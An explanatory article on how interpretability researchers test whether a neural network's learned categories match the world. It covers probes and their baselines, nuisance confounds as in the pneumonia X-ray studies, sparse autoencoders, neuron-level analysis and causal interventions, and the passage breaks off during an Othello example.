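# Verifying whether an AI system's learned perceptual or value categories match the world

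## What does it mean for a model's category to match the world?

Modern AI systems learn from examples how to tell a cow from a horse, or an insult from a joke, instead of following rules that engineers wrote. Engineers feed a neural network a large number of examples, and a training procedure adjusts its weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine how an input becomes an output) until the outputs are mostly right. Along the way, the network comes to treat some inputs alike and others differently. Each such grouping is a category, whether or not people have a word for it. Because these categories come from training, they have no written definitions to look up.

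Interpretability researchers try to recover these categories from the numbers inside the network. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this part of the field conceptual interpretability, the study of which concepts a system is using, such as "cat" or "election". Finding a category doesn't show that it matches the world. A state inside a model may become more active for pictures of cows because of the cows, or because of the grass they usually stand on. Similarly, a state that becomes more active for descriptions of cruel acts may be responding to the cruelty or only to the words used.

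### Activations and directions

A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers. For an image from MNIST, a standard test set of handwritten digits, the list has 784 numbers, one for each pixel in a 28-by-28 grid. The first layer computes many different weighted sums of these numbers, applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. A language model first converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, then processes these lists in much the same way.

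An activation, also called a hidden state, is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) splits a network at such a layer into an upstream part, which turns an input *s* into an activation *h(s)*, and a downstream part, which turns *h(s)* into the output. In this simplest arrangement, the input can affect the output only through *h(s)*. So if the output depends on whether the picture shows a cow, the activations for cows and for other things must differ somehow.

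An activation with *d* entries is a point in a *d*-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector in that space. To find how far an activation *h* lies along a direction *v* of length 1, multiply the matching entries and add the products:

*v · h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v_d h_d*

Take a toy layer with three entries and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). The activation (3, 1, 2) gets the score 1.8 + 0 + 1.6 = 3.4, and the activation (0, 5, 1) gets 0.8. With a threshold at 2, the direction now sorts inputs into two groups. Note that the category here belongs to no single entry, or "neuron". The concepts a network computes with need not line up with its neurons, though the two are not always far apart. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's workings about as sparsely as a sparse autoencoder does. (A sparse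 autoencoder is a second model, which researchers train to rewrite activations as sums of a few vectors from a large learned set, without any labels.)

A model's category can match the world even if nobody named that category in training. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, discuss a 2017 case in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, with no labels for praise or complaint. The value of one neuron nevertheless predicted a review's sentiment as well as the best systems of the day. The network wrote favourable text when the researchers held that neuron at one value and unfavourable text when they held it at another.

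The reviews contained words like "terrible", but Evo 2, a model of DNA, was trained on 9 trillion base pairs and no human language. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that the model's internal states pick out, among other things, prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA lodged in a bacterium's genome. Biologists have a word for these, but a model could just as well learn a grouping that no biologist has named.

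### Redness and ripeness

Suppose a fruit packer wants a network that detects ripe tomatoes, and tests candidate networks on 1,000 pictures, half of ripe tomatoes and half of unripe ones. In 980 pictures, the tomato is either both red and ripe or neither. In 10, it is ripe but green or yellow, as some varieties are, and in the other 10 it looks red but is not ripe. Redness is a nuisance here, meaning a property distinct from the target that tends to occur with it. The 20 pictures that show only one of the two properties are conflict cases.

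A perfect redness detector, used to detect ripeness, is right on 980 of 1,000 pictures, or 98%, but wrong on all 20 where colour and ripeness conflict. A second network that does respond to ripeness, but errs on 2 in every 100 pictures whatever the colour, also averages 98%.

| | All 1,000 pictures | The 20 conflict cases | A farm where 400 of 1,000 fruits are conflict cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of redness | 98% | 0% | 60% |
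| Detector of ripeness with scattered errors | 98% | about 98% | about 98% |

Average accuracy does not distinguish these two categories, and more pictures of the same kind will not help, since both averages will stay the same. The categories can be distinguished by looking only at the conflict cases. These are easy to miss, because a random sample of 50 from the 1,000 pictures has more than one chance in three of containing none. Someone must also have thought of colour before they can pick these cases out.

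### The hospital in the X-ray

Something similar happened with chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on images from a third source, in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly drawn positive image gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

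A network trained to detect pneumonia in images from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images pooled from both hospitals. It reached 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone, 0.733 on the NIH's alone, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The pooled score was higher because the labels marked 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images as pneumonia and only 1.2% of the NIH images. A network that can tell the hospitals apart can raise its pooled score by rating every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia, but this doesn't help it rank images within one hospital. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

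The researchers trained a separate network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The heatmaps showing this come from the hospital-identifying network, so they do not show that the pneumonia network also relied on the token.

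The better evidence for the pneumonia network is a controlled experiment. Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, a network scored 0.739 on pooled images from both hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana figures are rough, because only 39 images there were positive, but the direction is clear. The networks had learned features of both the lungs and the hospital, and the mix depended on how well the hospital predicted the label.

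Such a nuisance variable can occur even within a single hospital. Emergency-department scanners at Mount Sinai came from a different manufacturer than those on the wards, and their images were archived with inverted colours. A network distinguished the two departments without error, and their pneumonia rates differed (32.8% against 41.1%). The researchers noticed the inversion only later, when they checked the images by hand.

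*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) concludes that today's large pretrained image encoders still have this problem. A much-studied nuisance is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier classifier of collapsed lungs that had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Such a classifier works worst for untreated patients, who need it most. In the paper's own tests of a medical model called MedCLIP, the gap was far smaller, 0.840 against 0.812. However, the researchers inspected five images without a collapsed lung that were labelled "no drain", and three of them contained a drain. Wrong drain labels make the comparison less reliable, so the true gap could be wider.

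### Four questions about a category

Asking whether a model "has" the category of pneumonia, or of ripeness, means asking several questions at once, partly because researchers use the word "representation" differently. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word. It finds that some apply it to any internal state that carries information, some only to states in a form the system could use, and some only to states the system does use. Four questions cover most of the issues involved.

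An internal state *tracks* a feature when the two are correlated. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) measures this by mutual information, *I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R|z)*, where *R* is the state, *z* is the feature and *H* is entropy, the average surprise at learning a value. Mutual information is zero when *R* and *z* are independent. In the tomato pictures, redness carries about 0.86 bits of information about ripeness, out of a possible 1, so a redness detector tracks ripeness very well. Researchers usually test for tracking in a real network by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the feature from the network's activations.

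*Use* means that the model's output depends on the state. A state can carry information without being used, and many states in networks do. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of a tree's rings, which carry information about its age even if nothing makes use of it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, warns that being able to identify the hospital from a model's activations does not by itself show that the model relies on that information. It describes an experiment on UNI, a model for microscope images of tissue, in which a filter removed most of the information about where an image came from. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for identifying the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Most of what the activations carried about the hospital was evidently not needed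 for the diagnosis.

*Boundary match* means that the category agrees with the real-world feature in unusual cases. A model can use a category all the time and still draw its boundary in the wrong place. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* describes a classifier that separated wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, so it would label a wolf on a lawn as a dog. The prophage category in Evo 2 has a milder form of the same fault. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested the relevant sparse-autoencoder feature on new genomes. In some it responded cleanly to the viral stretches, and in others it gave a noisy signal or responded elsewhere.

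*Reference* is what the state is about, and even perfect agreement may not settle that. A stone on a windowsill warms and cools with the air, as the liquid in a thermometer does, so it carries the same information about temperature. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) considers the natural reply that only the thermometer has the function of representing temperature, then asks whether the thermometer represents anything in itself or only for the people who read it.

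A category can refer to something without having a perfect boundary. A horse in poor light might set off the internal state that normally goes with dogs. Landau and Keren (2026), following the philosopher Jerry Fodor, point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that correlation alone doesn't justify calling this a mistake, because the state might equally stand for "dog, or horse in poor light", which would make it correct. A state can only be wrong if it is about something in particular, which is why Harding makes the possibility of error one of three conditions for representation, along with information and use. Theories of reference differ on what determines what a state is about.

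### Three standards of comparison

A model's category could also be compared with at least three things: a property of the world, the concept people have, or the concept the designers intended. For a detector of ripe tomatoes, the property of the world is a stage in the fruit's development, which a laboratory can measure. Shoppers have a looser concept, something like "ready to eat", and judge it by colour and firmness. The packer who ordered the detector may have wanted neither, since fruit that is perfect today will be soft by the time it reaches a shop. A detector could match any one of these without matching the other two.

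They usually overlap enough that nobody asks which one a test has measured, but in the pneumonia study the differences matter. The property of the world is an infection in the lung. The labels came from radiologists' written reports, and for Mount Sinai the labelling software counted an image as positive whenever the radiologist explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility, a more generous rule than at the other two sites. X-ray findings are also not enough for a diagnosis, which depends on the patient's symptoms as well. A network with a perfect score against these labels would match what radiologists write, as classified by Mount Sinai's rule. It would take a different test to show whether the network matched the infection or would serve the screening task its designers had in mind. People's concepts can also be wrong about the world. Many people once counted whales as fish, and a model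 that agreed with them would have matched their concept but not the biology.

For perception, the property of the world usually has a name and a test that does not depend on anyone's opinion, such as a sugar measurement or a bacterial culture. For values, people disagree about whether such a property exists beyond human judgement. Even a modest term like "is socially toxic", which Li and colleagues list as hard to formalize, gets its working definition from human labelers. In practice, then, the model's value category is compared with the concept people have.

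## What can be read off a model's internal states?

Probes, the small classifiers that test whether an internal state tracks a feature, became popular in the study of language. Between 2016 and 2019, as Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers showed that probes could extract many features from a layer's activations, such as parts of speech, semantic roles and sentence length. Researchers have disagreed ever since about what such results prove.

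### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model distinguishes good service from bad service in restaurant reviews. The researcher runs a few thousand labelled reviews through the model, keeping its weights fixed, and saves the activations at one layer. The model computes a separate activation vector for every token (a word or word fragment). To represent each review as a single point in activation space, the researcher either averages the review's vectors or keeps only the last one.

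The probe gives each point a score:

*s(h) = w · h + b*

The researcher has to find the direction *w* and the number *b*. The simplest choice for *w* is the average activation for the good-service reviews minus the average for the bad-service reviews. A more common method is logistic regression, which converts the score *s* into a probability, *1/(1 + e^(−s))*, and adjusts *w* and *b* in small steps to make the correct labels of the training reviews as probable as possible.

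Next, the researcher tests the probe on reviews it was not fitted to. An activation in a modern language model has thousands of entries, so a probe has thousands of weights and can fit even random labels on a few thousand reviews. Its score on the training reviews therefore means very little.

Suppose a probe gives three held-out reviews with good service scores of 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three with bad service scores of 0.9, −0.2 and −1.0. With a threshold at 0, it classifies five of the six correctly, an accuracy of 83%. AUROC, which the X-ray studies call AUC, needs no threshold. It is the share of pairs, each with one good-service and one bad-service review, in which the good-service review scores higher. Only one of the nine pairs here, 0.3 and 0.9, is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

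A low score is weak evidence that the information is missing, because it may be at another layer or in a form that no single direction captures. A high score shows that the activations contain the information, but it could have got there in several ways.

### Memorised words and untrained networks

A probe can get a high score by memorising words. A probe for parts of speech, for example, can label "table" correctly because it was a noun in the training set, without using any grammar. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this, called the control task. The researcher gives every word a random label and keeps it the same wherever the word occurs, so "table" might always count as a verb. Because the labels follow no pattern, a probe can succeed only by memorising them.

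Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, apply this check to 12 properties of words and sentences. They train one probe on the real labels and another on random labels drawn with the same frequencies, then subtract the control score from the real score to get the probe's selectivity. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task has a selectivity of 5 points. One that scores 92% and 70% has a selectivity of 22 points, so it is better evidence despite its lower accuracy.

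The same reasoning favours simple probes. A probe that is a large neural network can memorise more labels, and it can compute a category that the model never computed, using the identity of the words alone. Most researchers therefore use linear probes or penalise complicated ones, though even linear probes can memorise quite a lot. Control tasks also need inputs that recur, as words do. Whole reviews almost never recur, so memorising random labels for them wouldn't help a probe on new reviews.

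A better check for whole reviews is to run the same analysis on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, and with that many tests, some spots will correlate by chance.

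The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Its weights were random, so this BERT had never learned a word of English. Among its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews, a number of components correlated with whether the sentence was favourable, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. The usual correction for multiple tests removes that particular finding. A larger version of the experiment is harder to dismiss. It used 1,000 sentences and compared the trained BERT with 100 randomly initialised copies, using the formula

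*p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (100 + 1)*

If no random network matches the trained one, *p* is about 0.01. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin. But the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random ones at any layer, though the gap between them tended to widen in later layers.

A probe can find sentiment in a random network because even random weights give each word its own list of numbers, so a review containing "terrible" has a different average from one containing "wonderful". The random layers scramble these numbers without erasing the difference, and the probe learns from its labels which differences matter. In a sense the result is correct, since the random network's activations do track sentiment, but they do so only because they preserve information about the words. Tracking is therefore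 a very weak property. The baseline doesn't show that BERT lacks a category for sentiment, only that we can't determine from this probe experiment whether training produced one.

In the paper's other two tests, the trained models did better than the random ones. For parts of speech, BERT's middle layers scored clearly above the random networks, though by a much smaller margin than over guessing. The test for the latitude and longitude of places used a small model from Pythia, a family that researchers built for studies like this. Here the random copies kept the trained model's word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words at the input), and only the later layers were random. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers stayed above 38%, clearly so by the end of the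 network. The relevant quantity is the gap between the trained and random layers, which is much smaller than the 45% that researchers would have credited to the model if they had used a probe with no baseline.

### Two scores with the same accuracy

A probe can pass these checks and still measure the wrong thing, or a mixture of the right thing and something else. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows this with a few lines of algebra. Let *T* be the target category, 1 for good service and 0 for bad. Let *N* be a nuisance, 1 for good food and 0 for bad. Now compare a probe whose score is exactly *T* with one whose score is *T + αN*, where *α* is some number between 0 and 1. With *α* = 0.8, the scores are:

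| Review | Score *T* | Score *T + 0.8N* |
|---|---|---|
| Good service, good food | 1 | 1.8 |
| Good service, bad food | 1 | 1 |
| Bad service, good food | 0 | 0.8 |
| Bad service, bad food | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, every review with good service scores higher than every review with bad service, so both probes have an AUROC of 1. But if we take a review with good service and bad food and change only the sentence about the food so that it praises the food, the score *T* stays at 1 while the mixed score rises from 1 to 1.8. If food and service are unrelated in the test set, the average gap between good and bad service is 1 on both scales (1.4 minus 0.4 for the mixed score), so the change moves the mixed score by 80% of that gap.

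When *α* is larger than 1, the mixed score puts some pairs in the wrong order, but only a few if food and service are correlated. Suppose that 90% of reviews with good service also praise the food, and 90% of those with bad service complain about it. The score fails only when the good-service review has bad food and the bad-service review has good food, which happens in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of pairs. A score with *α* = 2, which counts the food twice as heavily as the service, would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

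Klein then measured how much this matters in practice, using two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and four pairs of a target and a nuisance. One pair came from the restaurant reviews. Another used short biographies, with surgeon or nurse as the target and the person's gender as the nuisance. The other two used Amazon reviews, with negative sentiment as the target and either negation ("not", "never") or first-person words ("I", "my") as the nuisance. For each pair and model, Klein fitted 70 ordinary linear probes, varying the layer they read and the fitting method. Klein chose the training texts so that target and nuisance agreed in 90%, 70% or 50% of cases.

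The test used edits that change the nuisance but not the target. Crowd workers had already written such edits for the restaurant reviews. For the other texts, a language model made them, for example by turning "doesn't work" into "fails", or by swapping the pronouns and first name in a biography. Klein kept a pair of original and edited texts only if two language models both judged that the edit had changed the nuisance and not the target. Klein also ran placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms, to measure how much a score moves when neither the nuisance nor the target changes.

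The table gives results for probes trained on texts with 90% agreement. It covers only probes whose AUROC was, with good confidence, within 0.01 of the best probe's. The shifts are fractions of the gap between the two target classes.

| Target and nuisance | Best AUROC (Qwen, Gemma) | Shift in Qwen | Shift in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.966, 0.979 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
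| Occupation and gender | 0.998, 0.998 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Sentiment and first person | 0.993, 0.994 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |
| Sentiment and negation | 0.992, 0.994 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |

When someone rewrites only the food opinion in a review, the score from a "service" probe with an AUROC near 0.97 can move most of the way from one class to the other, whereas placebo edits typically moved scores by only 0.01 to 0.06. The probes also did poorly on reviews where food and service disagree. On those reviews, the Qwen probes within 0.01 of the best had an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.69, not far from the 0.5 expected from guessing.

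The restaurant figures are the most striking but also the least secure. They come from nine probes for Qwen and eight for Gemma, and the judges accepted only 86 of the 210 edits. Excluding the rejected edits affects the size of the result. For the somewhat larger group of Qwen probes within 0.01 of the best, the range was 0.61 to 1.15 on all edits and 0.46 to 0.89 on the accepted ones. The exclusion had little effect on which probes were more sensitive than others, and none of the ranges comes close to zero.

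Picking the most accurate probe does not help either. Across the four pairs, the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity to the nuisance ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, so more accurate probes tended to be either less or more sensitive to it, depending on the pair.

### Why the training texts matter

When Klein trained the probes on texts in which target and nuisance agreed only half the time, most of the effect went away. The simplest kind of probe shows why. Suppose that good service adds a vector *u* to the activation and good food adds a vector *v*, both of length 1, with some noise on top. The probe's direction is the average activation for good service minus the average for bad service. With 90% agreement, good food is present in 90% of the reviews with good service and 10% of the others, so the subtraction gives

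*w = u + (0.9 − 0.1)v = u + 0.8v*

The food vector ends up in the "service" direction because food differed between the two groups. If *u* and *v* are at right angles, flipping the food opinion moves the score by 0.8 of the class gap. With 50% agreement, the bracket becomes 0.5 − 0.5, the food term cancels, and *w = u*. More elaborate fitting methods give similar results, because a nuisance variable is useful evidence when it predicts the label 90% of the time but only noise at 50%.

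The two Amazon pairs confirm that the probes' sensitivity to nuisance properties comes more from the training texts than from any natural link between the properties. In ordinary reviews, negative sentiment is associated with negation but not with first-person words. Yet when Klein made both nuisance properties agree with the target 90% of the time, probes became at least as sensitive to first-person words (a median shift of 0.12 to 0.17) as to negation (0.05 to 0.06).

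Most of the effect disappears, but some can remain because *u* and *v* need not be at right angles. If they point partly the same way, even the clean direction *w = u* responds to food. In the restaurant reviews, the cosine between the two directions (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles) was between 0.65 and 0.83. Logistic regression can tilt *w* away from *v* to compensate. The best Qwen probes trained on balanced reviews had a net shift of 0.02 to 0.28, though individual reviews still moved by more than that in both directions.

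Balanced training texts require someone to have labelled the nuisance, and so do Klein's other remedies. One is to choose among probes by their AUROC on conflict cases. Another is to remove the nuisance's direction from the activations before fitting the probe. In the biographies, these two steps together reduced the Qwen probe's response to gender from 0.22 to 0.03 and lowered its AUROC by only 0.002. This worked because someone had already identified gender as a nuisance. Klein tested two models of moderate size, with one named nuisance at a time, so the result for food opinions doesn't show how the same probe responds to other features, such as the length of the review.

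### Categories found without labels

A probe only looks for categories that people have already named and labelled. If the model sorts its inputs in some way that nobody has thought of, no probe will turn it up. Sparse autoencoders start from the activations instead. A sparse autoencoder first converts an activation *h* into a much longer list of numbers *f*, nearly all of them zero. It then tries to rebuild the activation as a sum of learned vectors:

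*h ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_m v_m*

Training adjusts the vectors and the conversion together, so that the sum is as close as possible to *h* with only a few non-zero *f*s. Some versions add a penalty for every non-zero *f*, and others keep the *k* largest and set the rest to zero. Each vector, together with its number *f*, is a feature. Researchers hope that the few active features will correspond to the few things a passage is about, perhaps one for restaurants and one for complaints.

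A layer can have tens of thousands of features, all unlabeled. To label a feature, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and ask a large language model to describe it from them. They can test the description with a method called "fuzzing". They mark words in a set of passages. In some passages, the feature was active on the marked words, and in others it was not. A language model that knows only the description of the feature then judges which passages are marked correctly. The description gets a high score if those judgments are accurate.

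In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this pipeline against the random-network baseline. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. Most of the autoencoders had 64 times as many features as the layer had numbers, with only 32 active at a time. A language model then named and scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In many settings, features from the random networks scored close to those from the trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models than in the larger ones. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each word new random numbers every time it occurred, which removed even the information about which word it was.

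As with BERT, the words themselves explain a good part of this. A random network's activations still depend on which word it is processing, so an autoencoder can easily find a feature that is active only on the word "because". The description "active on the word *because*" then gets a perfect score. The score measures whether a description fits, regardless of whether the network had to learn anything for it to be true.

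Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained models, features became less tied to single words in later layers, while in random networks they mostly stayed tied to one word or a few at every depth. This suggests that features with a broad meaning, active on many different words, are the most likely to come from training. It also means that averaging a score over all features hides the most important distinction.

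Researchers rarely know which categories a model ought to have, so it is hard to say whether an autoencoder has found the right ones. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, avoided this problem by generating sentences with four known properties: active or passive voice, present or past tense, sentiment, and subject area. They ran about 380,000 sentences through two small language models and varied how strongly two of the properties were correlated, for example positive sentiment and science. They then looked for the single feature that best matched each property.

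Probes, which were trained on labels, matched the properties clearly better than any autoencoder until the correlation between two properties passed 0.9. So a probe is the better tool if researchers know what they are looking for. The autoencoders' features were cleaner than might be expected, since most responded to only one of the four properties. But each property was spread over many features, so no single feature represented past tense, for example, and it generally took about ten features to recover a property as well as possible. When Mueller and colleagues altered one feature, other properties often changed as well.

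The paper concludes that, with a good method, correlated properties do little harm unless the correlation is nearly complete. This is a more relaxed conclusion than Klein's, partly because the two studies measured different things. Mueller and colleagues measured how well a feature correlates with its target, and a mixed score like *T + αN* can do quite well by that standard. Klein changed only the nuisance and measured how much the score moved, which is a more direct test of what a category tracks. In Klein's 70% condition the correlation was only 0.4, yet the best Qwen probes for service still moved by 0.15 to 0.54 of the class gap when the food opinion changed. The finding that most features respond to one property is also limited, because only four properties were tested. A feature that responded to past tense and also to, say, long sentences would have counted as responding to only one.

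### The case for single neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed a poor guide to a network's categories. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as responding to mixtures of unrelated things, such as a neuron in an image model that was active for the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts. If this is right, a neuron's activity is hard to interpret until those concepts have been separated.

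In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that this was largely a mistake. Nick Cammarata made the boldest case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. He had worked on the early evidence for superposition and now thinks that he and others misread it. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a "pole". He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He argues that many neurons that seem to mix several jobs started with one and expanded from it during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

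Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the 90% comes from a preliminary audit. The figure also depends on what the researcher counts as one job and which activations they ignore as too weak. One of his examples is a neuron for the Titanic that also activates, more weakly, for other voyages and for steam engines and other technology of the period. Whether its category is "the Titanic" or something more like "the age of steamships" depends on where the researcher sets the cutoff for weak activations, and the network contains no label that would settle it.

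A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined a different Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model studied raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron, and a language model using only that description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is good evidence that the descriptions are about something real, but the test is easy to pass. The description "the Titanic" would pass even if the neuron is active for shipwrecks in general.

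Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examine both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for a question about password-cracking software and for a question about the Gospels. These topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its effect on the output, the neuron therefore has one category rather than two. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure does not measure how often a neuron contributes unrelated concepts in different contexts.

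A critical response, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the sparsity test from Goodfire's companion study to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. The post did not test the claim that most neurons have one job, so its results don't contradict that claim. They do mean that even if every neuron had a clear description, a full explanation of a single prediction could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons.

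Labels still help in finding a particular category. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons to detect harmful text without any labelled examples. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labels. Their advantage is that they are part of the network whether or not anyone studies it. A probe's direction depends partly on the texts chosen to train it, as Klein's results show, and an autoencoder's features depend on the autoencoder's design.

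The description of what an internal state tracks is still a guess, with the same problem as a probe's label. The descriptions "the Titanic" and "shipwrecks" predict almost the same activity on ordinary text, so telling them apart requires passages about other shipwrecks. Each set of such passages rules out one rival description, but not the rivals nobody has thought of. Reading activations can therefore support a claim that a state tracks a category on the kind of data tested, and that it does not merely follow the nuisance variables tested. Finding out whether the model uses that state requires an intervention.

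## Does the model use the categories found inside it?

A category can be easy to read from a network's activations and still play no part in its output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network in which this happens. It takes a number *x*, computes the activation *h* = (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs

*y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x*

A probe can read *x* perfectly from the first entry, *h₁*, but that entry has a weight of 0 in the output, so changing it has no effect on the output. Information about *x* reaches the output through *h₃* instead.

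Real networks can hold a lot of this unused information. One part of each layer in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768 before passing them on. The 3,072 numbers can therefore change in at least 2,304 independent directions without affecting the rest of the network.

Information can also matter for one purpose and not another. A language model that reads a toxic remark quoted in a neutral report may predict the next word, such as "removed", without drawing on the toxicity. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, tested this by breaking Gemma-2-2B's computations into sparse features and tracing which ones contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which contributed to the next word. Deleting the features that contributed only to the probe lowered its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the predicted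 word. Deleting the features that contributed only to the word changed it every time but barely changed the score, which fell to 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where deleting the probe's features lowered the score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the word in 25% of prompts.

Gemma may still use information about toxicity. Some features contributed to both the score and the word, and deleting those features changed the word in 38% of the toxicity prompts. The test also covered only the next word, and the same information might affect a later sentence.

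### Removing, copying and adding

To find out whether a model uses a state, researchers run the model up to a chosen layer, change the state by replacing the activation *h* with an edited version *h′*, and let the remaining layers compute as usual.

One edit removes a direction *v* of length 1:

*h′ = h − (v · h)v*

The activation (3, 1, 2) has a score of 3.4 along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Subtracting 3.4 times the direction leaves (0.96, 1, −0.72), which has a score of 0. If this change makes the model worse at tasks that need the category but not at other tasks, the model was relying on something along this direction. If performance stays the same, the model didn't need the direction for those tasks, or it has the same information somewhere else.

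Another edit copies an activation from one run into another, which researchers call activation patching. Makelov and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher saves the activation at one place in that run, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activation in place of its own. If the model now answers "Paris", the copied activation carried enough information about the landmark to determine the answer. The researcher can also copy only the score along one direction, from run *A* into run *B*:

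*h′_B = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B)v*

Copying from run *A*, (3, 1, 2), into run *B*, (0, 5, 1), along *v* gives (1.56, 5, 3.08). This changes the score to 3.4, the same as in run *A*, and leaves everything at right angles to *v* as it was in run *B*. A change in the output then suggests that *v* carries the difference between the two inputs.

The last edit, steering, adds a multiple of the direction to the activation: *h′ = h + βv*, where the researcher chooses *β*. If the output shifts as *β* grows, the direction can control the output. This is weaker evidence about what the model normally does, because a large *β* can push the activation to a value that no real input would produce.

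### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In the game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the discs' current colours.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a sequence of tile names, such as "E3", and the model learned only to predict the next one. The researchers didn't give it the rules or any picture of a board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because another copy, trained without the quarter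 of possible games that open on C5, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on test games.

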